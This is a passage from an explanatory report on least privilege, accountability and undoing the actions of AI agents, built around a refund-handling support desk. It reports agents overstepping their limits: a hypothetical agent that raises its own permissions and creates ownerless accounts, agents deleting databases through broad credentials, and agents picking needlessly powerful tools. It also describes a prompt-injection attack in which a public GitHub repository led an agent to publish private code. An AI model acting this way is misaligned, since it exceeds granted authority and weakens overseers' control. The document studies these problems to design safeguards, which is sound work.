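Task difficulty also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could use the hint only by working through it in writing, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. This helps auditors as long as hard tasks require written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

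These percentages can't be compared directly with the 26% from the choice-blindness study, because the experiments used different tasks and different definitions of a false explanation. The more useful difference is in how an auditor can check an explanation. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they could not have one shopper choose again with the stockings in another order and no memory of the first choice. Chen and colleagues could put the same question to the same model with the hint removed. If the support agent writes that it refunded $40 because the parcel went to the wrong address, the desk can remove that detail from the message and run the agent again. If the agent still grants $40, the stated reason probably wasn't necessary for the decision, though it might still have contributed, since another detail could have been enough by itself.

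### Whether machines owe fuller explanations than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. They suggest that this comes from overestimating how transparent people are. People justify their decisions by citing aims and beliefs, and judges, for example, are not expected to describe their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think that automated decisions should normally come with the same kind of justification, rather than an account of the program's inner workings.

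The psychological evidence supports their description of people. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* notes that technical disclosure may not help a court or a citizen understand why a result occurred. A customer who is told that her refund was refused because "the parcel was delivered more than 30 days ago" can check the date and challenge the refusal. She could not do that with a list of a billion weights.

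The health-care algorithm also partly supports their case. A fact about its aim that fits in one sentence exposed the problem: the algorithm predicted cost instead of illness. But a justification of a single decision, such as "this patient's predicted need is low", would have sounded reasonable and hidden the bias. The researchers also needed thousands of scores and medical records to show that the aim was causing harm.

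In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people in certain situations, and they discuss automated transport as an example. If a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road, "it detected an obstacle" is the sort of reason a human driver might give. But engineers who have to prevent the next incident need to know what in the camera image caused the false detection, and whether thousands of other cars have the same fault.

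The number of people affected is probably the best reason to demand more from software than from people. Mullainathan estimates that the health-care algorithm affected roughly 100 million people in the United States, while a biased hiring manager affects the applicants to one firm. People also know roughly from long experience how other people go wrong, but they have less basis for guessing which strange input will mislead a model. Because software is much easier to test, it can be reasonable to ask for more evidence about it even if the risk is the same.

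Clerks often misstate their reasons, so they should be checked too, and an agent should not be excused for the same weakness. The double standard that Günther and Kasirzadeh defend could also leave the public with less evidence about decisions than before, if the rules for software are so demanding that a company goes back to having managers decide by instinct.

A support desk could test its clerks and its automated agent the same way, by sending them invented complaints under different names and comparing the refunds. It would have to write many more complaints for the clerks, because they would recognise a repeat.

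## Bounded permissions and identities

Permissions limit the mistakes a person or program can make, while logs and experiments help an auditor find mistakes already made. Permissions also narrow any later investigation. If only two accounts at the support desk can issue refunds, an auditor looking into a wrong refund can ignore all the others.

### Least privilege and its enforcement

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, justifies the rule mainly by the damage it prevents when something goes wrong. It adds that the rule leaves an auditor fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

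The paper also recommends refusing access unless a rule permits it, which designers now often do with an allow-list. If the desk forgets to put a tool on the list, the agent fails at its task and somebody soon notices. If the desk instead lists what the agent may not do, anything it forgets to list is permitted, and the gap may go unnoticed for months. The system should also check every access, even during recovery and maintenance. The paper recommends scepticism about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

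For refunds, enforcement could work as follows. The agent has its own account, separate from the clerk's. When a ticket arrives, an access program gives the agent a credential, a secret string that other programs accept as proof of permission. The credential covers one customer and expires after 15 minutes. The model writes a refund request, and the agent software sends it with the credential to a gateway, a small program in front of the payment system. The gateway forwards the request only if the credential, the order and the amount all satisfy the desk's rules. The agent never holds the payment system's credential, so it can't bypass the gateway.

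An instruction telling the model never to refund more than $25 is much weaker. If the model misreads it, or a customer's message persuades the model to make an exception, the payment goes through.

Some agents also write and run code, for instance to sort a spreadsheet of orders. The desk can run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and little or no network access. Saltzer and Schroeder call the aim confinement, meaning that a borrowed program can use data but can't release them. A sandbox also limits accidents, since faulty code can delete only the copies inside it.

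### A permission set for the support desk

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents needs rules at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires a tool, the details of each call, the data returned to the model, and the authority passed to any sub-agent. The table applies these levels to the support desk.

| Level | Rule | Error it blocks | Error it leaves possible |
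|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up orders, change a postal address, issue a refund, send a confirmation | Deleting a customer's account | Any misuse of these four tools |
| Step | No refund until the agent has looked up an order on the customer's account | A refund with no order behind it | A refund for the wrong one of her three orders |
| Details of a refund | Only to the card used for the purchase; never more than the price paid; clerk's approval once refunds on an order pass $25; $500 a day in unapproved refunds | A refund of $5,512 on order 5512; a payment to a stranger | An undeserved refund of $20 |
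| Details of an email | Standard text, sent only to the email address on the account, which the agent can't change | Sending her details to a stranger | Confirming a refund that has failed |
| Data | One customer's orders and addresses, without card numbers | Leaking card numbers | Misreading her new address |
| Delegation | A sub-agent may only look up orders | A refund issued by the sub-agent | A wrong order number passed back to the main agent |

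The undeserved $20 refund passes every check because the gateway compares the request with a rule and has no information about whether the parcel arrived. But if the agent wrongly approved refunds all day, the rules would limit the loss to $500, or $15,000 over a 30-day month in which nobody noticed. Without the daily limit, an agent handling 2,000 tickets a day could give away $50,000 a day in $25 refunds. A clerk handling 60 tickets could give away $1,500, so the daily limit is far more important for the agent.

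The wording of a limit also matters. The $25 threshold covers all refunds on an order. If it covered each call separately, an agent that was refused a $40 refund could make two refunds of $20 instead. Signing limits for people have the same weakness, because a large invoice can be split into two small ones.

Permissions that are reasonable one at a time can be dangerous together. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adopts a rule that an agent should never have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The support agent has all three because it reads messages from strangers, sees customer records and sends email. Fixing the email's text and recipient in advance makes the combination much less dangerous but doesn't remove it. The desk could go further by having one agent turn the message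 into a short form and a second agent act on the form without seeing the message, though a false order number could still get through.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One common type of credential gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (project folder) its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two tools and requires no changes. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A credential limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this, but it wouldn't let the assistant repair code, which might be the user's next task.

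Their proposed answer is elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with few permissions and temporarily buys more from a limited budget. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of the combination it already has, the multiplier is

1 ÷ (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three dangerous properties and 3 with two. The software never allows the third. A property still counts after the permission behind it expires, because the agent may still have the sensitive data in its working text. The model has access to the prices and can give up permissions it no longer needs, while separate software enforces the limits. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet shown how well this works in practice.

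### Job roles, signing limits and dismissal

Employers usually assign permissions by job role. A clerk's login lets her edit any customer's address all day, because resetting her permissions for each ticket would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can therefore work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is.

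This is an advantage over role-based access, but an incomplete one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task description can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. If the complaint reads "please sort out all my orders", software has to decide whether that includes refunding them. Withholding one credential also achieves little if the agent can find a broader one in a file. Agents have deleted company databases using overly broad credentials.

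Signing limits and separation of duties restrict people further. Under separation of duties, for example, a cashier doesn't also keep the books. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* compares separation of duties to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

These controls often fail or are missing. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveyed its members about workplace frauds they had investigated, covering 2,402 cases. The main weakness was a lack of controls in 33% of cases, and in another 19% someone overrode existing controls. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together. Larger frauds may need more people, so collusion doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap. The sample includes only frauds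 that investigators found, so it can't show how many the controls prevented.

When an action requires a second approval, a second agent running the same model as the first is a poor substitute for a second employee. A message that misleads one agent may well mislead the other, whereas dishonest employees have to find each other and agree to collude. A clerk's approval or a fixed rule in the gateway is a more independent check.

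Software can enforce an agent's limits at every call. A paper signing limit is weaker, since a clerk with a $25 limit can sign for $100 and the finance team may not find out until the end of the month. But payment software can also block the clerk's $100 payment, so this advantage, like that of automatic logs, doesn't depend on using an agent.

The threat of dismissal prevents some misuse that the other controls miss. A clerk who finds that her login opens the payroll file will probably leave it alone, partly out of decency and partly because she could lose her job. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in ACFE's cases, but those cases include only people the threat failed to deter, and nobody knows how many others it stopped.

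Permission limits that rely on fear of punishment don't work on an agent, which has no job to lose. Parkinson and colleagues describe an older scheme that gave human users a budget for risky permissions and expected them to use it carefully, because anyone who used it up quickly was more likely to be audited. An agent "has no fear of audit", they write, so software has to enforce the budget. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, more generally doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and make decisions people can't interpret.

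Agents may also assume they should use any access they have. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Kolt asks what unstated limits apply to an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. A new employee given the same task would have some sense of what the boss would object to. A company that uses an agent should write down any limit it cares about, and preferably enforce it in software.

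### How widely organisations and users grant permissions

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve one action, and users can write allow-rules to skip the prompt for certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule as of June 2026.

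A rule that lets the agent list files is harmless, but Anthropic found that 5% of rules allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed or silenced prompts and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

These figures describe settings and don't measure how often commands did harm. Turning off prompts may remove less protection than it seems to, since paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default, in a mode that ignores the broadest allow-rules, so current practice may differ.

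Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers more kinds of agent. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through Anthropic's public API. It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way.

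Both percentages come from Claude, Anthropic's model, which read each call with its instructions and conversation history and judged which safeguards were in place. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. Claude also couldn't see safeguards outside the text, such as a gateway not mentioned in the instructions, so the share of calls with some technical limit could be higher than estimated. The percentages describe calls rather than companies, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

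People and conventional programs also have too many permissions. In 2023, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that accounts on the main cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes a larger study by two security companies, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), the workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days, and 31% of the workers could change or delete sensitive data. These companies sell security products and have an interest in alarming figures. Someone may also need an unused permission later, for example for year-end accounting.

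In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions developers had granted with those the code appeared to need in 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% had more than they needed. In one task-management application, each of five functions needed one database permission but held six, so the function for listing tasks could also delete them.

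Yeboah-Duako and Datta then tested reduced permissions in five of the applications. Only 21 of the 31 functions they tested still worked as before on Amazon's real service, so their method probably underestimates what some programs need. This result also helps explain why developers grant too many permissions, since a missing permission breaks the program at once while an unnecessary one may never cause trouble. An agent's needs are harder to predict than those of these applications, whose code was fixed and open to inspection.

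Unused permissions become more dangerous when an agent inherits them. An employee may never open most of the files her login can reach, but an agent using the same login might search them all. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could take on. Third-party skills, which are add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, can also go beyond what their tasks require. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 of these skills and confirmed that 6,590, just under 10%, took such actions.

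Many organisations also let credentials last far longer than they should, although a 15-minute credential like the one in the support desk example is technically easy to issue. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of user accounts on Amazon's cloud with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

### Shared accounts and delegation

Permissions also affect who can be held responsible, because a system grants them to an account and logs actions under that account's name. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a principal and describe it as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. But if three agents and a nightly script at the support desk share one service account (meant for programs), the payment system's log can't show which of them issued a wrong refund.

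An agent can act with authority delegated by a user or under its own identity. If it uses the clerk's login, its refunds look like hers, much as Fujitsu's transactions could appear under a subpostmaster's login. If it has its own account, the log distinguishes its actions from the clerk's but may not show who gave it the task. A useful record identifies both the agent and the person who assigned the task, for example "refund agent, acting for this clerk, on this ticket".

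The delegation chain gets longer if the clerk assigns a complaint to one agent and that agent asks a second to check the order. Each handover should therefore include the original request and pass on only the authority the subtask needs.

Nirupam Samanta, writing in 2025 for ISACA, an association for IT auditors, imagines an agent assigned to improve a system's performance. The agent rewrites a configuration script and raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. Auditors later find no ticket or human approval, only a log entry reading "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." In another hypothetical case, an agent creates hundreds of short-lived accounts that have no named owner and disappear before anyone can review them.

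The more basic fault in Samanta's first case is that the agent could change its own permissions. Samanta presents the case as a failure of accountability, but the log entry is accurate as far as it goes. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* anticipated the permissions problem in 1975 with the question of whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. To answer it, someone has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, and whether he can change who controls that list.

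*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve another agent's access to it, which an ordinary permission review can miss. At the support desk, an agent that can't see card numbers might be able to approve a second agent's request for them. The simplest protection is to require a named person's approval before any agent grants permissions to itself or another agent.

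### Legal proposals for tying actions to people

A company with good account management can usually trace its own agents' actions to an employee. Tracing is harder when the agent belongs to a stranger. A shop that receives a fraudulent order from an unknown agent may have no way to find out who owns the agent.

The law article *How to Count AIs* proposes two kinds of identity for AI. "Thin" identity connects every action an AI takes to a human principal, so that the law can hold someone liable. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable goals. Distinguishing them is difficult because agents can be copied, split or merged, and a single agent may use several models. Kolt also argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability for harm.

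Thin identity is the more useful of the two for a wrong refund because the customer mainly needs to know which company must correct it. But the person the log links to the refund isn't always at fault. The log might name the clerk who opened the ticket when an engineer had set the gateway's limit wrongly. A rule that automatically blamed the clerk would then be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next error.

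To provide both kinds of identity, *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would provide the link to people. According to the article, AIs would share control of an A-corp only with others that have the same goals, because they would need its resources to pursue those goals. Each A-corp would then become a stable unit that responds to the threat of liability.

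The proposal is meant to give machines something to lose. It depends on agents having lasting goals and protecting the money they need to achieve them, and a support agent that handles one ticket and stops may do neither. Like an underfunded company, an A-corp with little money could also leave its victims unpaid unless the law required it to hold capital or insurance.

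## Undoing actions: restoration, compensation and what cannot be undone

After a company traces a wrong refund to one of its agents, someone still has to correct the refund. Software offers several ways to do this, but most work only if someone set them up before the mistake.

### Transactions, versions and snapshots

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To move $40 between two ledger accounts, for example, a program must subtract it from one and add it to the other. The database logs each old value before overwriting it. If the program crashes between the two changes, the database uses the log to restore the first account's original balance.

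A rollback works only until the program commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. Waghmare and Sufi ran into this limit when they tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a common database program. The tool commits each update before it replies to the agent, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to undo.

Keeping the transaction open until somebody has checked the result would cause other problems, because a database usually locks the records a transaction uses. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes how long transactions delay shorter ones that need the same records. It cites an analysis in which deadlocks, where transactions wait for each other and none can continue, increase with the fourth power of the number of records each transaction uses. Doubling that number would make deadlocks 16 times as frequent. An agent that locked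 a customer's record for an hour while it waited for a clerk's approval could block everyone else who needed that record.

An ordinary transaction also covers only one database, but the support desk's task involves a payment system and an email server as well. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends transactions to an agent's whole task. The software commits the task only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, it rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

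Version control programs such as Git keep a history of saved versions, called commits. A programmer can undo a commit by adding a new one that reverses it, which preserves the history much as a bookkeeper's reversing entry does. The programmer can also reset the project to an older commit, which may drop later commits from its current history. Both methods cover only files under version control. Similarly, according to Anthropic, the rewind feature in Claude Code can reverse edits that the agent made with its own editing tools but not changes made by shell commands.

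A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. Staff can restore one without knowing exactly which changes were wrong, but doing so discards every change made after the copy. If the support desk takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. and restores it at 4 p.m. to correct one address, it loses 14 hours of other people's work. Backups have also failed when companies needed them.

Software can always cut an agent's working text back to an earlier point, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, but the agent itself can be difficult to restore after an update. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring the old instructions may not be enough, because the earlier version may also have depended on particular tool versions, settings and memory formats. It recommends testing the whole recovery procedure beforehand.

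### Delayed deletion and staged release

Under delayed deletion, a program hides a record when someone deletes it and erases it later, perhaps after 30 days. Until then, restoring the record is easy. Some email programs similarly hold a message for a few seconds before sending it, and show an "undo send" button until it leaves. Delayed deletion uses storage, and it can be a problem when a customer has asked the company to erase her data.

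Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests show how much recovery can depend on small details of a program. They typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. When the page itself saved each change on the computer, the draft returned in every browser. Closing a tab can therefore be reversible on one page and lose the user's draft on another.

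Staged release limits how much a company may have to undo. The company gives a new version of its software to a small share of users, checks the results, and then extends it to more. A support desk with 2,000 tickets a day might send 5% of them, or 100, to a new version of its agent. If the new version refunds everyone who mentions a late parcel, the desk can discover this while the other 1,900 tickets still go to the old version.

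Rare faults can easily get through. If the new version makes a serious mistake on one ticket in 1,000, the chance that the first 100 tickets include at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or just under 10%. The desk would need about 3,000 tickets for a 95% chance of seeing one, and someone would still have to notice it.

### Sagas

A saga divides a long task into short transactions and pairs them with compensating transactions. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ, and Cᵢ compensates for Tᵢ, the system guarantees that it will either complete all the steps or run

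T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

where Tⱼ is the last step that succeeded. The compensations run in reverse order. Each transaction commits straight away, so other people can use its records while the saga continues.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use airline bookings to explain how compensation differs from restoring an old value. Suppose a flight has 50 bookings and a saga adds one, making 51. Two other passengers then book, making 53. If the saga fails and the system restores the value to 50, it loses the two later bookings. A compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 52. For Korth and colleagues, too, the key aim of compensation is to leave the effects of later, dependent transactions intact.

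Suppose the message the support desk received about the move was a hoax. The customer still lives at 12 Mill Lane and her parcel arrived safely, but the agent has already changed her address to 8 Park Road, refunded $40 to her card and sent her a confirmation.

| Step | Compensating step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Change the address to 8 Park Road | Write back 12 Mill Lane if the record still contains 8 Park Road | Restored, unless a parcel has already gone to the wrong house |
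| Refund $40 | Charge her card $40, if she agrees or the desk's terms allow it | Compensated; her statement shows both payments |
| Email a confirmation | Send a second email that explains the mistake | The first email remains in her inbox |

The order of the steps affects how much can be undone. If the desk discovers the hoax after the refund but before the email, the saga software can charge the $40, restore the address and send no email. If the agent had sent the email first, the customer would have received a confirmation of something that never happened. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action* advises leaving the action that is hardest to reverse until last. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. Once the pivot has succeeded, the software no longer undoes earlier steps, so every later step must be one it can safely retry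 until it works.

Undoing earlier steps is sometimes the wrong response to a failure. If the customer has moved and the payment system is down, reversing the address change would send her next parcel to her old house. The desk should keep the new address and try the refund again later. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. It needs no compensating transactions if every step will eventually succeed.

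Compensation can fail too. If a bank credits the wrong account, the owner may withdraw the money before the bank can reverse the credit. *Enterprise Integration Patterns* notes that banks then try to collect the debt and sometimes have to write it off. Compensation can also go wrong because of timing. In an example from arc42's *Saga pattern*, a charge times out, the software assumes it failed and issues a refund, and then the original charge goes through. If the compensating program has a bug, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest running alternative code or having a programmer repair the program by hand. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical.

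Automatic compensation also requires the software to detect that something is wrong. A crash or a refused payment triggers it, but a wrong refund that goes through without an error is treated as a success. If the desk discovers the hoax a week later, the saga has already finished, and someone has to start the compensating steps manually.

### Whether an agent can undo its own mistakes

The programmer of a conventional script knows its steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each one. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so some systems have the model choose the compensating actions too. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this approach because the model may choose the wrong operation or give it the wrong details. For example, an agent that confused an order number with a refund amount could make the same mistake when it charges the money back.

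*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead requires an explicit compensation for each action that changes an outside system. By the paper's own account, rollback is the part of its design furthest ahead of the software companies now run, and undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents. If one agent changes an address and a second sends a parcel there, restoring the old address does not redirect the parcel.

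Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested how well agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard can return to an earlier state. They took tasks an agent had completed, went back to a point partway through, let the agent go off course from there, and then had it try to get back to that point. They checked whether it had succeeded by replaying the rest of the original actions and seeing if the task still came out right. Comparing screenshots alone would have missed hidden changes, such as an altered settings file.

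In tests of proprietary and open-source agents, the agents seldom restored the earlier state when they carried on with the task. They succeeded more than ten times as often when explicitly told to return to a particular state. Accurate recovery also improved their chances of finishing the task, but poor recovery could make matters worse.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent that could not repair its mistake because it had misunderstood what happened. A user asked Gemini CLI, a Google programming agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the missing folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to rely on people and on systems outside the agent,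 such as backups that the agent can read but not change. That seems right, especially when the agent is wrong about what it did.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi divide agent actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for irreversible ones. They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to software.

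| Class | What recovery involves | Share of the 536 tools | Support desk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | 62.1% | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | 5.8% | Changing an address, if the database keeps the old one and nobody outside has acted on the new one |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | 3.4% | A refund the desk may charge back itself |
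| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | 7.3% | A refund that the customer must agree to return |
| R4, irreversible | No adequate recovery | 21.5% | Emailing the customer |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. R1 is small partly because exact restoration is possible only when the prior state was fully recorded, the authority to write it back already exists, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

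The need for existing authority can conflict with least privilege. If the support agent's credential expires after 15 minutes and someone notices the wrong address an hour later, the agent no longer has authority to correct it. A clerk with lasting access could still correct it, but the agent's action would no longer qualify as R1 because undoing it would require another person's help. *Always-On Agents* found no work in its survey that tested whether an agent could reverse its external effects after its authority had expired.

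The 21.5% figure reflects how the registry labels tools and is a poor guide to how often agents take irreversible actions. The registry classifies each tool by its broadest effect, then allows lower classes for specific uses. For example, the general tool for writing to an SQLite database is in R4, although Waghmare and Sufi reversed some of its updates by saving the old values first. AI also helped draft the labels, which are still provisional.

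Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry on 75, or 50.7%. He chose a less reversible class for 67 and a more reversible class for six. He made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so his review was not an independent check.

The 50.7% also understates agreement across the registry, because the sample included every tool in the small middle classes, where agreement was worst. He agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels he checked, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. When each class is weighted by its size in the registry, agreement is about 74%, and his ratings would put roughly 31% of the tools in R4 instead of 21.5%.

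Much of the disagreement was over assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could perform the recovery. The R1 result is especially relevant to a company deciding how much freedom to give an agent, because the labels that held up worst were on tools marked fully restorable, which a company would be most inclined to let an agent use without asking.

### Later work lost in a rollback

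A rollback that restores the earlier state exactly can also erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file removed both edits in all four versions of the file they tried.

They compared this with two more careful methods. The first restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person to handle. The second merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the later one. The merge worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it also left the file unchanged, because software can't reliably determine which words to keep.

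Similar problems occurred without snapshots. In a Git test, a contributor made a commit after an agent had made one. A command meant to undo the agent's commit instead removed the contributor's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work survived. In an SQLite test, an agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state and destroyed the row. A check that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

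Such losses are easy to prevent for a single record. The support desk can tell the database to restore 12 Mill Lane only if the current address is still 8 Park Road. If a clerk has since entered a third address, the command does nothing and the clerk's correction stays. Waghmare and Sufi tested reverse updates of this kind in SQLite. The updates preserved later work in every case, but the tests did not include two people writing at the same moment.

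### Shares of tools and shares of calls

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from the same sample as its figures for safeguards and has the same limits. Claude judged each call from text that may not mention a backup or a later check by a person, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

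The 0.8% is much lower than the 21.5% mainly because Anthropic counted every use of a tool, while the registry counts each tool once, even if nobody uses it. Agents use harmless tools far more often. A programming agent might read and edit files 200 times before it publishes anything. Agents that make many calls, as programming agents do, also carry more weight in the sample. The definitions may differ as well.

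A particular agent's share of irreversible calls can also be far from the 0.8% average. The support agent looks up an order, changes an address, issues a refund and sends an email. One of these four calls is irreversible, so its share is 25%, about 30 times the average.

Small percentages add up over a long session. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a session of 100 calls contained at least one would be

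1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. The same calculation gives about 8% for a session of ten calls and 98% for one of 500.

The calls in a session are not independent, because an agent that sends one email often sends several. Suppose one session in 20 sends 16 emails among its 100 calls and the other 19 send none. Irreversible calls still make up 0.8% of all calls, but only 5% of sessions contain one. With the same average, that share could be as high as 80%, if no session had more than one irreversible call, or as low as 0.8%, if the irreversible calls filled whole sessions. Anthropic could not link the API calls into sessions, so the true figure within this range is unknown.

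Clustering would help a company, because the company could put its strictest limits on the few tasks that need them. But with clustering, one of those tasks may produce 16 mistaken emails instead of one when it goes wrong.

None of these figures measures harm. Most emails to customers are presumably correct, so nobody needs to recall them. A reversible action can also do serious damage before someone reverses it, for example if a hospital's software hides a patient's allergy for an hour.

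### Human means of reversal

Many of the ways human institutions undo actions don't require a saved copy. Consumers in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The customer returns the goods and the seller refunds the money. A cooling-off period like this protects people from their own hasty decisions as well as from a seller's mistakes. The shop has the same duty whether a clerk or a software agent took the order.

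An appeal lets someone ask a different person to reconsider a decision. The appeal body can hear new evidence and choose a remedy that nobody had planned, such as back payments to a person who wrongly lost a benefit. Appeals are slow, though, and cannot reverse some losses, such as the time subpostmasters spent in prison on convictions that were later quashed.

Published work on AI agents contains little about procedures for reversing or challenging an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public sources, mostly research papers. Information about the tools that agents use was clearly visible in 40 of them, a means of recovery in two, and a way to challenge an agent's action in one. The sample was not representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, although customers can't use an appeal process they have no way of finding out about.

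Correcting entries work much the same way for people and software, but people are better at inventing a remedy for an unusual mistake. Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of phoning a customer to ask her to ignore a letter already in the post. An AI agent might suggest the same call, but a conventional script can only run the compensations somebody wrote for it.

Delays also give people time to undo mistakes. If a clerk writes a letter at 10 a.m. and the post goes at 5 p.m., a colleague who spots a mistake at 3 p.m. can take the letter out of the tray. Someone who has posted a cheque can ask the bank to stop it before the recipient cashes it. A company that replaces the office post with instant email may not realise that it has removed a safeguard, because nobody designed the post as a safety measure.

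Software can restore the delay. The support desk could hold its confirmation emails for an hour and its refunds until the end of the day. This would be more dependable than the post tray because it would apply to every message and one command could cancel a whole batch. However, customers would wait longer, and the delay helps only if somebody checks the queue before the emails and refunds go out.

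Some automated systems are deliberately designed without a way to reverse actions. A card company can often reverse a payment after a dispute, but no company has that power over a Bitcoin transfer. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, the sender normally gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. This appeals to sellers who worry about customers disputing genuine payments, but it doesn't protect a person or an agent that pays the wrong account.

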